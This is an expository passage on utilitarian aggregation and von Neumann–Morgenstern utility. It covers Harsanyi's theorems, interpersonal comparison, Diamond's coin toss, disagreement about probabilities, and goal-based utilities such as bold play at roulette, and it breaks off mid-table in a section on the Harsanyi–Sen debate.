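The 1955 theorem has three premises. First, each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the four VNM axioms. Second, so does the overall ranking, which orders lotteries from better to worse all things considered. Third, the overall ranking satisfies the Pareto condition: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another and someone finds it better, it is better overall, and if everyone finds the two equally good, they are equally good overall. These premises imply that overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights.

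Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people uses only substitution. For each of the two patients, it starts by giving death a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1. Life with a disability has a utility of a for Ana and b for Ben. On the overall scale, both patients dying has a utility of 0 and both being in full health has a utility of 1.

1. Let w be the overall utility of Ana being healthy and Ben dead, and v the overall utility of Ben being healthy and Ana dead.
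2. Suppose Ana lives with her disability and Ben dies. Ana finds her disabled life exactly as good as a gamble with probability a of full health and 1−a of death, and Ben is dead either way. By the Pareto condition, this outcome is as good as a gamble with probability a of "Ana healthy, Ben dead" and 1−a of both dying. Its overall utility is therefore wa. In the same way, Ben living with his disability while Ana dies has an overall utility of vb.
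3. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, both patients live with their disabilities on heads and both die on tails. In the second, only Ana lives on heads and only Ben lives on tails. Each patient has an even chance of disabled life and an even chance of death in both tosses, so neither patient has a preference, and the tosses are equally good overall.
4. Let x be the overall utility of both patients living with their disabilities. The first toss is worth ½x and the second is worth ½wa + ½vb, so x = wa + vb.

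The same steps work for any other pair of results. Overall utility is 1 when both patients are healthy, so w and v add up to 1.

The plus sign comes from probability theory, because the value of the second toss is an average over its two results. The Pareto condition then extends the sum to an outcome in which both patients live. The proof also assumes that any result for Ana can occur together with any result for Ben. Harsanyi used this assumption without stating it. Later proofs don't need it, but without it the weights may not be unique.

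An egalitarian might object to step 3. The first toss never leaves one patient alive and the other dead, and some people would think it better for that reason. The Pareto condition doesn't allow this preference, because neither patient's own prospects are better in the first toss than in the second.

### The impartial observer theorem

Harsanyi's 1953 argument starts from a thought experiment. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he imagines someone who prefers capitalism to socialism because capitalism has made him a millionaire. This may be a reasonable personal preference, but nobody would call it a moral judgment. It would become one, Harsanyi thought, if the person chose between the systems as though he had the same chance of ending up in every social position. With n people, each position has a probability of 1/n. If the choice also satisfies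 the VNM axioms, the value of a system is

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n,

the average of everyone's utilities. The chooser doesn't have to be literally ignorant of his position, but must try to disregard it.

In Harsanyi's later versions, the observer takes on each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. A further premise, the "principle of acceptance", requires the observer's preferences about life as Ben to match Ben's own. If Ana's disabled life has a utility of 0.8 and Ben's has 0.5, curing Ana gives the observer an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75, and curing Ben gives ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 1 = 0.9, so the observer would cure Ben.

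But this calculation assumes that being Ana in full health is as good as being Ben in full health. The principle of acceptance determines how the possibilities within Ben's life compare with each other, but not how his life compares with Ana's. Suppose the observer puts death at 0 for both, Ana's healthy life at 1 and Ben's healthy life at 0.3. A cure is then worth 0.2 to Ana and 0.15 to Ben, so the observer would cure Ana.

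The observer's role in the thought experiment is also demanding. Mongin and Pivato point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that somebody who ignores all their own preferences has more or less given up their identity, so it is unclear who is making the judgment. They also doubt that anyone could take on all the relevant preferences of Cleopatra or Shakespeare.

The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment, the "original position", but reached a very different result. In it, people choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they are. Rawls thought they should use the maximin rule, which selects the arrangement whose worst position is best. He argued that they would have no basis for assigning probabilities to positions and would care much more about securing a tolerable minimum than about gains above it. He also compared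 positions by people's shares of goods such as income, rather than by their utilities.

Harsanyi's rule and maximin can disagree sharply when both are applied to utilities. In one society of a hundred people, 99 have a utility of 0.9 and one has 0.4. In another, everyone has 0.41. Harsanyi's observer chooses the first society because its average is 0.895, compared with 0.41 in the second. Maximin selects the second, and would do so even if only one person in a billion were badly off. Maximin therefore breaks the continuity axiom, because the smallest chance of the worst position outweighs everything else. Harsanyi called it a highly irrational decision rule and considered Rawls's use of it a technical mistake.

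Rawls's doubt about the probabilities is harder to dismiss. Knowing nothing about which person you will be is not the same as knowing that the chances are equal. Mongin and Pivato explain that if observers may form their own probabilities, there will be as many overall utility functions as there are observers. Insisting on equal chances as a way of treating people equally would put an ethical premise into an argument that was supposed to derive ethics from rational choice under ignorance. There are also positions between the two, such as a rule Thibault Gajdos and Feriel Kandil derived in 2008 that combines the lowest utility with the sum.

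### Why equal weights need comparisons between people

The aggregation theorem doesn't determine whom the clinic should cure, because it leaves the weights open. With the utilities above, curing Ana adds 0.2w to overall utility and curing Ben adds 0.5v. Ben should get the cure unless Ana's weight is more than 2.5 times his. Any positive weights are compatible with the premises, so a director who gives Ana three times Ben's weight breaks no axiom and never goes against a preference that both patients share.

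Requiring equal weights imposes no constraint by itself, because multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten reverses the ranking by unweighted total without changing her preferences. The director who favours Ana threefold could triple her utilities and say that both patients count equally. Harsanyi acknowledged in 1955 that each observer would have their own weights. He later proposed choosing the scales so that the weights were equal, which Mongin and Pivato regret because nothing in the theorem justifies it.

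The economist Amartya Sen objected that a utilitarian rule ought to set its weights independently of the utility functions it adds up. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, replied by restating the theorem for a rule that applies the same weights to every possible set of utility functions. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, show that the weights must be equal if exchanging utilities between people never makes an outcome better or worse. This answers Sen's formal point, but the exchange condition is plausible only if a utility of 0.8 means the same for Ana as for Ben. Choosing the utility scales therefore already requires a comparison between people.

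If we can say whether one person is better off than another, equal weights do have a definite meaning. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that comparing levels of well-being is enough, without comparing the sizes of gains. Suppose that exchanging Ana's and Ben's levels of well-being never makes an outcome better or worse. Choose scales that already include the weights, so that overall utility is a plain sum. Then for any two levels s and t,

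u_Ana(s) + u_Ben(t) = u_Ana(t) + u_Ben(s).

Rearranging shows that the gap between u_Ben and u_Ana is the same at t as at s. The two functions therefore differ only by a constant, which does not affect which total is larger. Multiplying Ana's utilities by ten now requires multiplying Ben's by ten as well. This does not settle whether these utilities measure amounts of well-being, a question that Sen and the economist John Weymark pressed against Harsanyi.

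Harsanyi thought that people compare utilities all the time. A family with one nut left at the end of a trip may have to decide who needs it most, whatever their philosophical scruples. He said we make such comparisons by imagining ourselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes and background. Someone who hates fish, for example, will misjudge how much a fish lover enjoys fish if they forget to allow for the difference in taste. After allowing for such differences, we have to assume that the other person's reactions are much like our own. No observation can test this assumption, but we also rely on it when we believe that other people have feelings at all.

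This is a good argument against refusing to compare people, but it gives much less support to a precise ratio. The clinic's decision may depend on whether a healthy life means 2 or 3 times as much to Ana as to Ben. Harsanyi expected some disagreement, and in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* he says only that different people's comparisons will usually be close enough to show that the task isn't hopeless.

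Some economists avoid the problem by setting the utility of each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, then adding the utilities. This method is called relative utilitarianism, and Edi Karni and others have derived versions of it from axioms. It needs only information about each person's own preferences, and it prevents the director from tripling Ana's utilities.

Its drawback is that the comparison now depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose a new treatment could give Ben, but not Ana, a far longer healthy life, and Ben finds ordinary full health as good as a one-in-three chance of that longer life and a two-in-three chance of death. The longer life now has utility 1 for him. Full health falls to ⅓ and disabled life to ⅙, so the ordinary cure is worth the difference, about 0.17, compared with 0.2 for Ana. By this method, the clinic should now give the cure to Ana instead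 of Ben, even if it can't offer the new treatment and neither patient has changed any preference about the original options.

A defender could fix one list of every conceivable outcome in advance. The clinic's choice would then depend on how each patient feels about paradises and torments that neither will ever experience. And equal ranges would still treat the two travellers alike, although one cares far more about getting the top destination.

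### Which preferences count

Even with a common scale, maximizing the sum of utilities can require repugnant acts. If ten people would each gain 0.1 from watching someone be humiliated and the victim would lose 0.9, the humiliation would raise the total by 0.1.

Harsanyi rejected this. He excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum because he held that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and goodwill towards one person can't create a duty to help that person hurt another. This excludes the hostile part of a sadist's personality from the moral community, but not the sadist himself. Harsanyi later excluded all "external" preferences, meaning preferences about other people's lives. This rule also covers meddling without malice. Sen and Williams give the example of a man who doesn't want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that a particular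 woman not read it. They argue that the strength of the second wish doesn't make it morally more important than the first.

Harsanyi also filters preferences to correct mistakes. A patient with pneumonia may ask for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. He actually prefers B, but his "informed" preference, the one he would have if he knew and used all the relevant facts, is for A. Harsanyi counts only informed preferences and also sets aside "spurious" ones, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a taste someone has talked themselves into because it is fashionable.

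These filters make the theory more attractive, but they don't follow from the theorems. The filter on malice even conflicts with the Pareto condition as it stands. Suppose one man, out of spite, prefers that a stranger's grave be vandalised, and everyone else is indifferent. The Pareto condition implies that the vandalism is better overall, but Harsanyi's filter gives the man's preference no weight. To remove the conflict, Harsanyi has to apply the condition to filtered preferences instead. He must also assume that these satisfy the VNM axioms, and somebody must decide which preferences pass the filters.

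Heath (1988) objected that Harsanyi stopped applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory strictly when he excluded choices made in haste or strong excitement. Heath thought the result was inconsistent and could threaten individual freedom. The charge of inconsistency seems too strong, because a theorem about rational preferences can be applied to the preferences people would have after careful thought. On freedom, Harsanyi replied in effect that judging a preference mistaken doesn't justify coercion. For example, we may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink without having the right to stop him from drinking. Harsanyi thought coercion was justified only to prevent utterly intolerable harm to the person or serious harm to bystanders.

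The remaining objection is that the filters depend on values and beliefs that the theorems don't supply. Harsanyi admitted that he had to use his own best information to work out another person's informed preferences, so observers with different information will reach different answers. He also praised the German philosopher Leonard Nelson for distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate interests, but complained that Nelson gave no clear test for telling them apart. Harsanyi did not supply a general test either. Two impartial observers who accept both theorems could therefore still disagree about whether, say, a wish to see a criminal suffer is malice or a sense of justice.

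### A coin toss for a single dose

Suppose the clinic has one dose of a drug that Ana and Ben need equally. It could give the dose to Ana or toss a coin for it. The economist Peter Diamond argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) that the toss is better, because it gives Ben a "fair shake".

The axioms rule out this preference for the toss. Let A be the outcome in which Ana gets the dose and B the outcome in which Ben gets it. The patients' needs are equal, so A ~ B. By independence, replacing one A with B in a mixture makes no difference, so ½A + ½B ~ ½A + ½A, which is just A. The toss is therefore as good as giving Ana the dose. Diamond concluded that the overall ranking shouldn't have to satisfy the axioms, even if each person's own ranking does.

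Replacing independence with a weaker condition may not be enough to make the coin toss better than A. Both possible results of the toss are exactly as good as A. The toss is therefore no better than A under any theory on which a gamble is as good as a sure outcome whenever each of its possible results is as good as that outcome.

In *Nonlinear social welfare functions* (1975), Harsanyi replied that someone who chooses for society should be at least as rational as someone who chooses for themselves. Sen answered that this assumes what is in dispute, since Diamond's example tests whether rationality requires the axioms for such choices. Harsanyi also replied that Ana and Ben had already taken part in a "great lottery of life", in which each had the same chance of being the person who now gets the dose, so another toss adds nothing from the impartial observer's position.

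Ben probably won't accept that reply, because if an imaginary draw before birth makes it fair to give Ana this dose, it makes it equally fair to give her every dose from now on. Simon Grant and colleagues argued in 2010 that an observer may reasonably treat a chance of being someone else differently from a chance of getting something. If so, the imaginary lottery can't replace the real one.

In *Weighing Goods*, Broome replies by keeping the axioms and describing the outcomes more fully. Ben is treated unfairly if the clinic simply gives Ana the dose, but not if he loses a fair toss. "Ana gets the dose after a fair toss" is therefore a better outcome than "Ana gets the dose and nobody considered Ben". If the dose adds 1 to the recipient's utility and unfair treatment takes 0.1 from the other patient's, the toss is worth 1 and simply giving Ana the dose is worth 0.9, so the axioms allow Diamond's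 preference. Because the unfairness is bad for Ben in particular, it belongs in his own utility, and Broome can keep the Pareto condition too.

This description also explains why one toss is enough. Suppose tossing for the dose were better than giving it directly to the person who would have won, and past chances didn't matter. When the coin landed for Ana, the clinic would again be choosing between giving her the dose and tossing for it, so it would have to toss again, and so on without end. But if the toss is good because it gives Ben a fair chance, the first toss has already given him one, and the clinic doesn't need to toss again.

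Broome's reply depends on how outcomes are individuated, so somebody has to judge that unfairness is a real difference between outcomes and how bad it is. The theorem doesn't determine whether the disvalue of unfairness is 0.1 or 0.001, which matters when tossing a coin delays treatment. As with Maurice's holidays, Broome's reply also requires people to rank options that can't exist, such as the certainty that Ana will get the dose after a fair toss.

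Other economists change the rule instead. Mongin and Pivato describe a rule by Elchanan Ben-Porath and colleagues that uses several sets of weights, each covering every combination of person and coin result. It calculates a policy's weighted average under each set and takes the lowest as the policy's score. With the four sets of weights in Mongin and Pivato's example, the scores are as follows.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected total | Score |
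|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Ana the dose | Ana 1, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Toss for the dose | Ana 1, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| A treatment that works for both or neither | Ana 1, Ben 1 | Ana 0, Ben 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Harsanyi's sum gives all three policies the same value. The new rule favors equal chances, as Diamond wanted, and equal results, as the egalitarian wanted. The wish for equal results had no role in the proof of the aggregation theorem. But Mongin and Pivato find it unclear how to choose the sets of weights, so the rule leaves more numbers unspecified than Harsanyi's did.

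### When people disagree about probabilities

The 1955 theorem uses lotteries with given probabilities, so everyone agrees about the chances. People facing real decisions often disagree about the probabilities, and then the theorem's premises can contradict each other.

In Broome's example of a flooded valley, the farmers' average utility will be 0.7 with flood defences and 0.5 without them, whichever side of the river floods. Anyone who counts all the farmers equally should therefore prefer the defences, whatever probability they give to each side flooding. But every farmer is 80% confident that their own side will escape, so they all oppose the defences. The Pareto condition then implies that it is better not to build them.

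Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the conflict is general. Suppose two people's preferences and the overall ranking satisfy Savage's axioms, which let each person have their own probabilities. Suppose also that the Pareto condition holds and that the two people agree about at least one pair of options. Then, if their utility functions differ by more than a change of scale, they must assign the same probabilities to every event.

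Two possible states of the world are enough to show why. Suppose a northern farmer gives the first state probability p and a southern farmer gives it probability q. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the Pareto condition makes overall utility a weighted sum of their expected utilities, with weights α and β. An outcome then contributes αp·u_North + βq·u_South in the first state and α(1−p)·u_North + β(1−q)·u_South in the second. But Savage's axioms require the overall ranking to use the same utility function for outcomes in every state. The ratio of the weights on the two farmers' utilities must therefore be the same in both states, so p/q = (1−p)/(1−q), which is true only if p = q.

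In the valley, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2 for the state where the south floods. If α and β are equal, respecting everyone's expectations means giving northern farmers four times the weight of southern ones if the south floods, and a quarter of the weight if the north does. Each group would therefore count for more in the state where it gets rich than in the state where it is ruined.

Weakening Savage's version of independence doesn't remove the contradiction, so economists have examined the Pareto condition more closely. Mongin calls agreement like the farmers' "spurious unanimity", because they support the same policy for incompatible reasons. One response is to apply the condition only to final outcomes, which involve no uncertainty, and let the planner use a single set of probabilities. The planner may then build the defences against the wishes of every farmer. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey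 and Mathias Risse also pointed out that a final outcome in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. Being "rich", for example, leaves open what the money will bring. They constructed a case in which the planner's preference between two options keeps reversing as the description becomes more detailed.

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise in 2004 that applies the Pareto condition only to options whose results depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. Overall utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and the planner's probabilities are a weighted average of everyone's. The restricted condition doesn't apply to the farmers' case, because they disagree about which side will flood.

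Mongin and Pivato show that even the restricted Pareto condition can still apply to spurious agreement. Suppose Ana and Ben have caught the same infection, which has a 49% chance of being strain 1, a 2% chance of being strain 2 and a 49% chance of being strain 3. One drug works on strains 1 and 3, and another only on strain 2. Ana's test rules out strain 3 and Ben's rules out strain 1, but neither has seen the other's result. Each is now 96% confident that the first drug will work. They agree on that probability and prefer that drug, so the condition requires ranking it above the other, and averaging their probabilities gives the same 96%. But a doctor who has seen both tests knows that the infection is strain 2 and that the first drug will fail.

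## Fifth view: an agreed goal selects a utility function

The clinic's choices were hard partly because they involved many concerns, including each patient's health, what each patient thought of it, and fairness between patients. Many decisions are narrower. For the moment, a student may care only about passing an exam, or a chess player only about winning a tournament. On the fifth view, a goal that everyone concerned accepts can settle what the axioms leave open, so that only one utility function is right in that context.

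### When only success matters

Suppose that nothing about the result matters except whether the agent reaches a stated goal. There are then only two outcomes. Let success have a utility of s and failure a lower utility of f. An option with probability p of success has an expected utility of

p·s + (1−p)·f = f + p·(s−f).

Since s−f is positive, the option with the highest expected utility is the one with the highest chance of success, whatever the values of s and f. Wellman and Doyle (1991) note in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* that any two-valued function with success above failure will represent such a goal. These functions are all positive affine transformations of one another, so they are the same VNM utility function on different scales. The simplest is threshold utility, which is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so expected utility equals the probability of success.

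With no outcome between the best and the worst, the axioms leave no intermediate utility undetermined. The argument therefore depends entirely on the claim that there are only two outcomes.

### A hundred dollars and a roulette wheel

A man has $100 and must have $200 by morning. His only chance is an American roulette wheel, where a bet on red pays even money and wins with probability 18/38, or about 47%. Chen et al. (2012) study a similar gambler, who survives only if he reaches his target.

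He could stake everything on one spin, or make smaller bets until he either has $200 or is broke. Lehman, Leighton and Meyer, in *Gambler’s Ruin*, derive the chance of success for bets of a fixed size. If he starts with n bets' worth of money and needs T bets' worth, it is

(rⁿ − 1) / (r^T − 1),

where r is the chance of losing a spin divided by the chance of winning it, here 20/18. For $1 bets, n is 100 and T is 200.

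| Stake on each spin | Chance of reaching $200 | Average money at the end |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 47.4% | $94.74 |
| $50 | 44.8% | $89.50 |
| $10 | 25.9% | $51.71 |
| $1 | about 1 in 38,000 | about half a cent |

Small bets do so badly because the man ends up staking more in total, and the casino keeps, on average, one nineteenth of every dollar staked. On a single $100 spin, he loses $5.26 on average. With $1 bets, he plays about 1,900 spins on average before he finishes, so he stakes about $1,900 and loses about $100, which is all the money he had.

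The general strategy, known as bold play, is to stake everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Someone with $75 who needs $200 would stake all $75. After a win, they would have $150 and stake $50. If they lost that bet, they would still have $100 and would stake all of it. Their overall chance of reaching $200 is about 34%. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play in an unfair even-money game.

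Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, explains the proof. Let F(x) be the chance of success under bold play for someone who has x, and let w be the chance of winning a spin. The main step is to show that a single departure from bold play never helps. For every possible bet y,

w·F(x+y) + (1−w)·F(x−y) ≤ F(x).

So whatever strategy the gambler follows, the expected value of F never rises from one spin to the next. At the end, F is 1 if the gambler has reached the target and 0 if he is broke, so its expected final value is the strategy's chance of success. That chance can't be higher than F was at the start.

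The goal determines the utility function, but it may not determine which bet to make. The person with $75 does equally well by staking only $25, because a win leads to $100, a loss leads to $50, and the overall chance is again 34%. The best bet also depends on the rules. Suppose the casino caps stakes at $60 and the gambler has $99. If he stakes $60 and loses, three straight wins take him from $39 to $198, just short of the $200 goal. If he stakes $59 and loses, three straight wins take him from $40 to $200. When wins are rare enough, the smaller stake is better. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, proved that with some caps bold play is not optimal in any unfair even-money game.

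Someone who values every dollar equally shouldn't play at all, since every row of the table leaves less than $100 on average. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $200 has a utility of 1, this person's utilities differ from those of the man with the deadline only in the value of keeping $100, which is 0.5 for this person and 0 for the man. A single spin has an expected utility of 0.474, so it is a good bet for anyone who values keeping the $100 at less than that. Both sets of preferences are consistent, and the axioms give no reason to prefer one to the other. But given his goal, the man would be making a mistake if he stayed in his room with his $100 or bet it a dollar at a time.

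### What a draw is worth

A draw in chess normally scores half a point, but its value to the player depends on the tournament. Suppose a player's only goal is to win the event, and in the last round she plays her one remaining rival. If she is half a point behind, a draw is as useless as a loss. If she is half a point ahead, a draw is as good as a win. If they are level, a draw leads to a play-off, and if she has an even chance of winning that, the draw is worth ½.

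Suppose she can choose between three openings with the following chances. The last three columns give her chance of winning the tournament.

| Opening | Win | Draw | Loss | If a draw is worth 0 | If a draw is worth ½ | If a draw is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Balanced | 35% | 40% | 25% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Solid | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

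She should play the sharp opening if she is behind, the balanced one if they are level and the solid one if she is ahead. Her goal is the same in all three cases, although her attitude to risk seems to change from reckless to cautious.

The value of a draw is the chance that she will win the tournament after drawing. Wellman and Doyle cite I. J. Good's 1962 proposal to evaluate positions during a game in the same way, by the probability of reaching the goal from them. Unlike the 0.8 that the patient gave to life with a disability, this number can be factually wrong. If her rival has won nine of their last ten play-offs, ½ is probably far too high. The sharp opening is best whenever a draw is worth less than about 0.17, so she may need to change her plan. Anyone who shares her goal can look at the same record and dispute her number. The strongest point in favour of the fifth view is that fixing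 a goal turns some questions that looked like matters of taste into questions of fact.

### Small worlds

Both examples isolate a decision from the rest of a person's life. Savage called such an isolated problem a "small world", as opposed to the "grand world", which includes everything that might ever matter to the person. He thought we couldn't do without small worlds. Following the proverb "look before you leap" literally would mean choosing one policy for your whole life in the light of everything that might happen. Savage thought nobody could plan even a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

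But a final outcome in a small world still has uncertain consequences in the grand one, as being "rich" did for the farmers in the valley. In Savage's example, a man choosing between a sedan and a convertible can't yet know how much he will enjoy either.

The two-outcome argument therefore needs to assume that, in the grand world, every way of reaching the goal leaves the rest of life equally good in expectation, and that the same holds for every way of failing. If success is worth less by one route than by another, the agent can't compare the routes by their chances of success alone. For example, the man who needs $200 might have a better chance of getting it from his sister's purse than from the casino, but having $200 after robbing his sister may be much worse to him than having won it. Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world, and thought it took judgment and experience.

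Wellman and Doyle make a similar point with a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which the monkey has bananas can differ in how long it took to get them, how good they are and whether it slipped on a peel along the way. Many of these outcomes are worse than ones with no bananas. Wellman and Doyle therefore use a weaker definition, under which something is a goal if having it is at least as good as not having it, all else being equal. This fits how people normally talk about goals, but it determines much less about how outcomes rank. One outcome ranks above another only if it meets every goal that the other meets and is the same in all other respects. The definition doesn't determine how to choose between competing goals. Achieving a goal can even make things worse overall, because of other changes that come with it.

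Failures can also differ in value. If the lender would accept $100 in the morning and wait a week for the rest, keeping the money is no longer worth 0 to the man with the deadline. If it is worth more than 0.474, he should not bet on the wheel. Threshold utility also leads to odd choices after success. With $200, he would refuse a coin toss between losing $1 and winning $1 million. That makes sense if the toss is tonight, the debt is due in the morning and losing would cost him his life. It would be absurd as a general attitude to money, although it satisfies all four axioms.

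### Goals that come in degrees

Many goals can be met to different degrees. Suppose two rescue coordinators agree that their goal is to save as many lives as possible. One plan is certain to save 100 people, and the other has an even chance of saving 210 or nobody.

The goal ranks saving 210 people first, then saving 100, then saving nobody. If saving 210 has a utility of 1 and saving nobody has a utility of 0, the risky plan has an expected utility of 0.5, so the choice depends on whether saving 100 has a utility above or below 0.5. A coordinator whose utility is proportional to lives saved gives it 100/210, or about 0.48, and takes the risk, while one who gives it 0.6 chooses the certain rescue. Neither cares more about saving lives than the other does, and the goal "save as many as possible" doesn't determine which plan they should choose.

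The first coordinator might argue that a rescue service makes many such choices, so it should go by the average. If the service faced 1,000 of them, with independent risks, always taking the risky plan would have about a 93% chance of saving more people than always taking the certain one. This is a good argument for a service that will make that many similar choices, but it is weaker for a single large rescue, or if the same storm would make all the risky plans fail together.

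Replacing the goal with a threshold removes the disagreement, but someone has to choose the threshold, and that choice is also a choice of risk attitude. The certain plan is best if the goal is to save at least 100 people, but the risky plan is best if the goal is to save at least 150, because the certain plan can't save that many.

The textbook chapter *Making Good Choices* has an example in which changing the goal reverses a choice. At a student fund-raiser, two booths charge $1.50 for a game, and all the money they make goes to the student government. Players lose an average of about 67 cents a game at the faculty booth and about 61 cents at the student booth. A visitor who wants to keep their money should play at the student booth, but one who wants to help the student government should play at the faculty booth, which raises more per game.

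But this advice applies when the goal is to raise as much as possible on average. Suppose instead that the student government needs a fixed sum and already has $5 more than that when the last visitor comes to play. The faculty booth's top prize is $15, so there is a 1 in 24 chance that playing there will leave the organisers short. The student booth's top prize is $6, which they can afford. A helpful visitor should now choose the student booth. Both versions of the goal fit the words "make the fund-raiser a success".

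### Every utility function as an uncertain target

More generally, Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) showed in *Expected Utility Without Utility* that any bounded, increasing utility function can be read as the chance of meeting a target that the agent is unsure about. This makes it doubtful that talk of goals constrains the utility function by itself.

To see how, rescale the function so that it runs from 0 to 1. It then has the same form as a cumulative probability distribution, which gives the chance that an uncertain quantity is no higher than x. Call that quantity the target, T, so that u(x) is the probability that T is at most x. If an option yields each outcome x with probability P(x), and T is independent of which outcome occurs, the option's chance of meeting the target is

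P(x₁)·u(x₁) + P(x₂)·u(x₂) + …,

which is exactly its expected utility. A known target gives a threshold function that jumps from 0 to 1 at one point. Averaging many such functions, each weighted by the probability of its target, can produce any increasing curve between 0 and 1.

The coordinator who values 100 lives at 0.6 therefore chooses as if there were a required number of rescues, with a 60% chance that 100 would be enough. The coordinator who values lives in proportion to their number chooses as if every requirement up to 210 were equally likely. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, proved a matching result for Savage's axioms. If an agent obeys them, we cannot tell from its choices whether it is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target.

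The outcomes don't have to be amounts of anything. The agent only needs to be able to rank them, because "increasing" can refer to the agent's own ranking. On this reading, even the person who would rather see the world end than scratch a finger has a target. If their utility for the end of the world is 0.4, they choose as if there were a 40% chance that it was good enough. So if people may have any target they like, advising them to maximise the chance of meeting it rules out no utility function.

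This reading tells us more only if there really is a target. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of a government contractor, who often has exact specifications to meet, while a commercial firm has to guess what its customers will require. The firm is uncertain about something real and can reduce that uncertainty by asking customers. The target is much less clear for a person choosing between ordinary gambles. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that it might be the value of walking away from the decision, a minimum the person must reach but doesn't know exactly, or what someone in their position could fairly expect. They admit that they find none of these completely convincing. They also propose that people are averse to risk because they think low targets are the most likely. This explains risk aversion if people do have such beliefs, but it only redescribes their cautious choices if we infer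 the beliefs from those choices.

The equivalence holds only if the target is independent of the option's results, which may not be true. Suppose a saver needs a certain income after inflation. A 5% return might be enough when prices are stable but not when they are rising quickly, so no single utility for "a 5% return" represents the goal. Bordley and LiCalzi propose measuring both returns and the target after inflation, which changes how we describe the outcomes. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that the target reading doesn't always work when outcomes have several attributes, such as a home's price and location.

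### Who has to agree

The man at the roulette wheel may only need to accept his own goal. For groups, Bordley and LiCalzi distinguish a target that the whole group shares from targets that its members hold separately. In their example, the members of a university department all want it to be excellent, which they define as ranking in the top five nationally. They may still disagree about how many publications that will take. This is a disagreement about probabilities, so they can compare evidence and, if that doesn't settle it, average their estimates.

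If each professor mainly wants to improve their own reputation, the department again faces Harsanyi's problem of combining different people's utilities. It could maximize the chance that every professor meets their target, or the chance that at least one does. Suppose one plan gives two professors independent chances of 0.9 and 0.3 of meeting their targets, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.6. The chance that both succeed is 0.27 under the first plan and 0.30 under the second, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.93 under the first and 0.80 under the second. The better plan therefore depends on which rule the department adopts, and the professors' separate goals don't determine that rule.

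The rule also affects the group's attitude to risk. If every member is risk-averse with an exponential utility function, a group that wants to meet at least one member's target will be more risk-averse than any of them.

When people disagree about goals, Bordley and LiCalzi suggest looking for a higher-level goal that they share. In their example, a company's finance officer cares about profit, its operations officer about innovation and its sales officer about market share. All three may accept long-run prosperity as the real aim and disagree only about what it requires. Some of that disagreement is factual, such as whether a company that stops innovating will still be profitable in ten years. But the officers may also disagree about whether a small, safe and very profitable company counts as prosperous, which evidence about the future won't settle. A more general goal is easier to agree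 on, but more of the original dispute then becomes a dispute about what the goal means. The same may happen if investors agree on the goal of long-run growth.

Agreeing to pursue a goal also doesn't show that people care about nothing else. Wellman and Doyle point out that adopting a goal usually combines a desire with a commitment to act. The members of a chess team can commit to winning a match and still prefer to lose if winning would badly damage their health. If we assigned them threshold utility because of this agreement, we would be treating a commitment to win one match as a full account of their preferences.

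Agreement doesn't make the goal right, either. Two burglars may agree that all that matters is opening a safe, and threshold utility will correctly rank their methods by the chance of success. The owner of the safe has no reason to accept that ranking. Even a member of the group can question the goal, as a professor might if the department rose in the rankings by neglecting its students. Humeans will accept this, because they think a goal is only another preference and the utility function follows from it. Those who think some preferences are mistaken will say that nobody should have certain goals, even if a utility function represents them correctly.

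People who have freely accepted a goal have some reason to act on it, since others may be relying on them. People who bear the results without having agreed to anything don't have that reason. Suppose the man with the deadline has children who need his $100 for food. Keeping the money may be worth nothing to him, and one spin of the wheel is clearly his best choice. But a week without food may matter as much to the children as the debt, and his goal doesn't determine how much weight that should have.

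## Does von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measure how good an outcome is?

If Ana's and Ben's utilities share a common scale, Harsanyi's theorems imply that curing Ben is better. But these utilities come from the gambles each patient would accept, while utilitarians want to add up well-being, or how good an outcome is for the person concerned. If VNM utility can differ from well-being, Harsanyi may have shown how to add up VNM utilities without giving anyone a reason to be a utilitarian.

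Amartya Sen raised this objection in the 1970s, and Weymark formalized it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991).

### How the two totals can disagree

Suppose we could measure well-being directly, and everyone's VNM utility was the square root of their well-being. A government has to choose between two policies that affect two people.

| Policy | Well-being | Total well-being | VNM utility | Total VNM utility |
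|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 and 0 | 10 |
| Equal | 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 and 6 | 12 |

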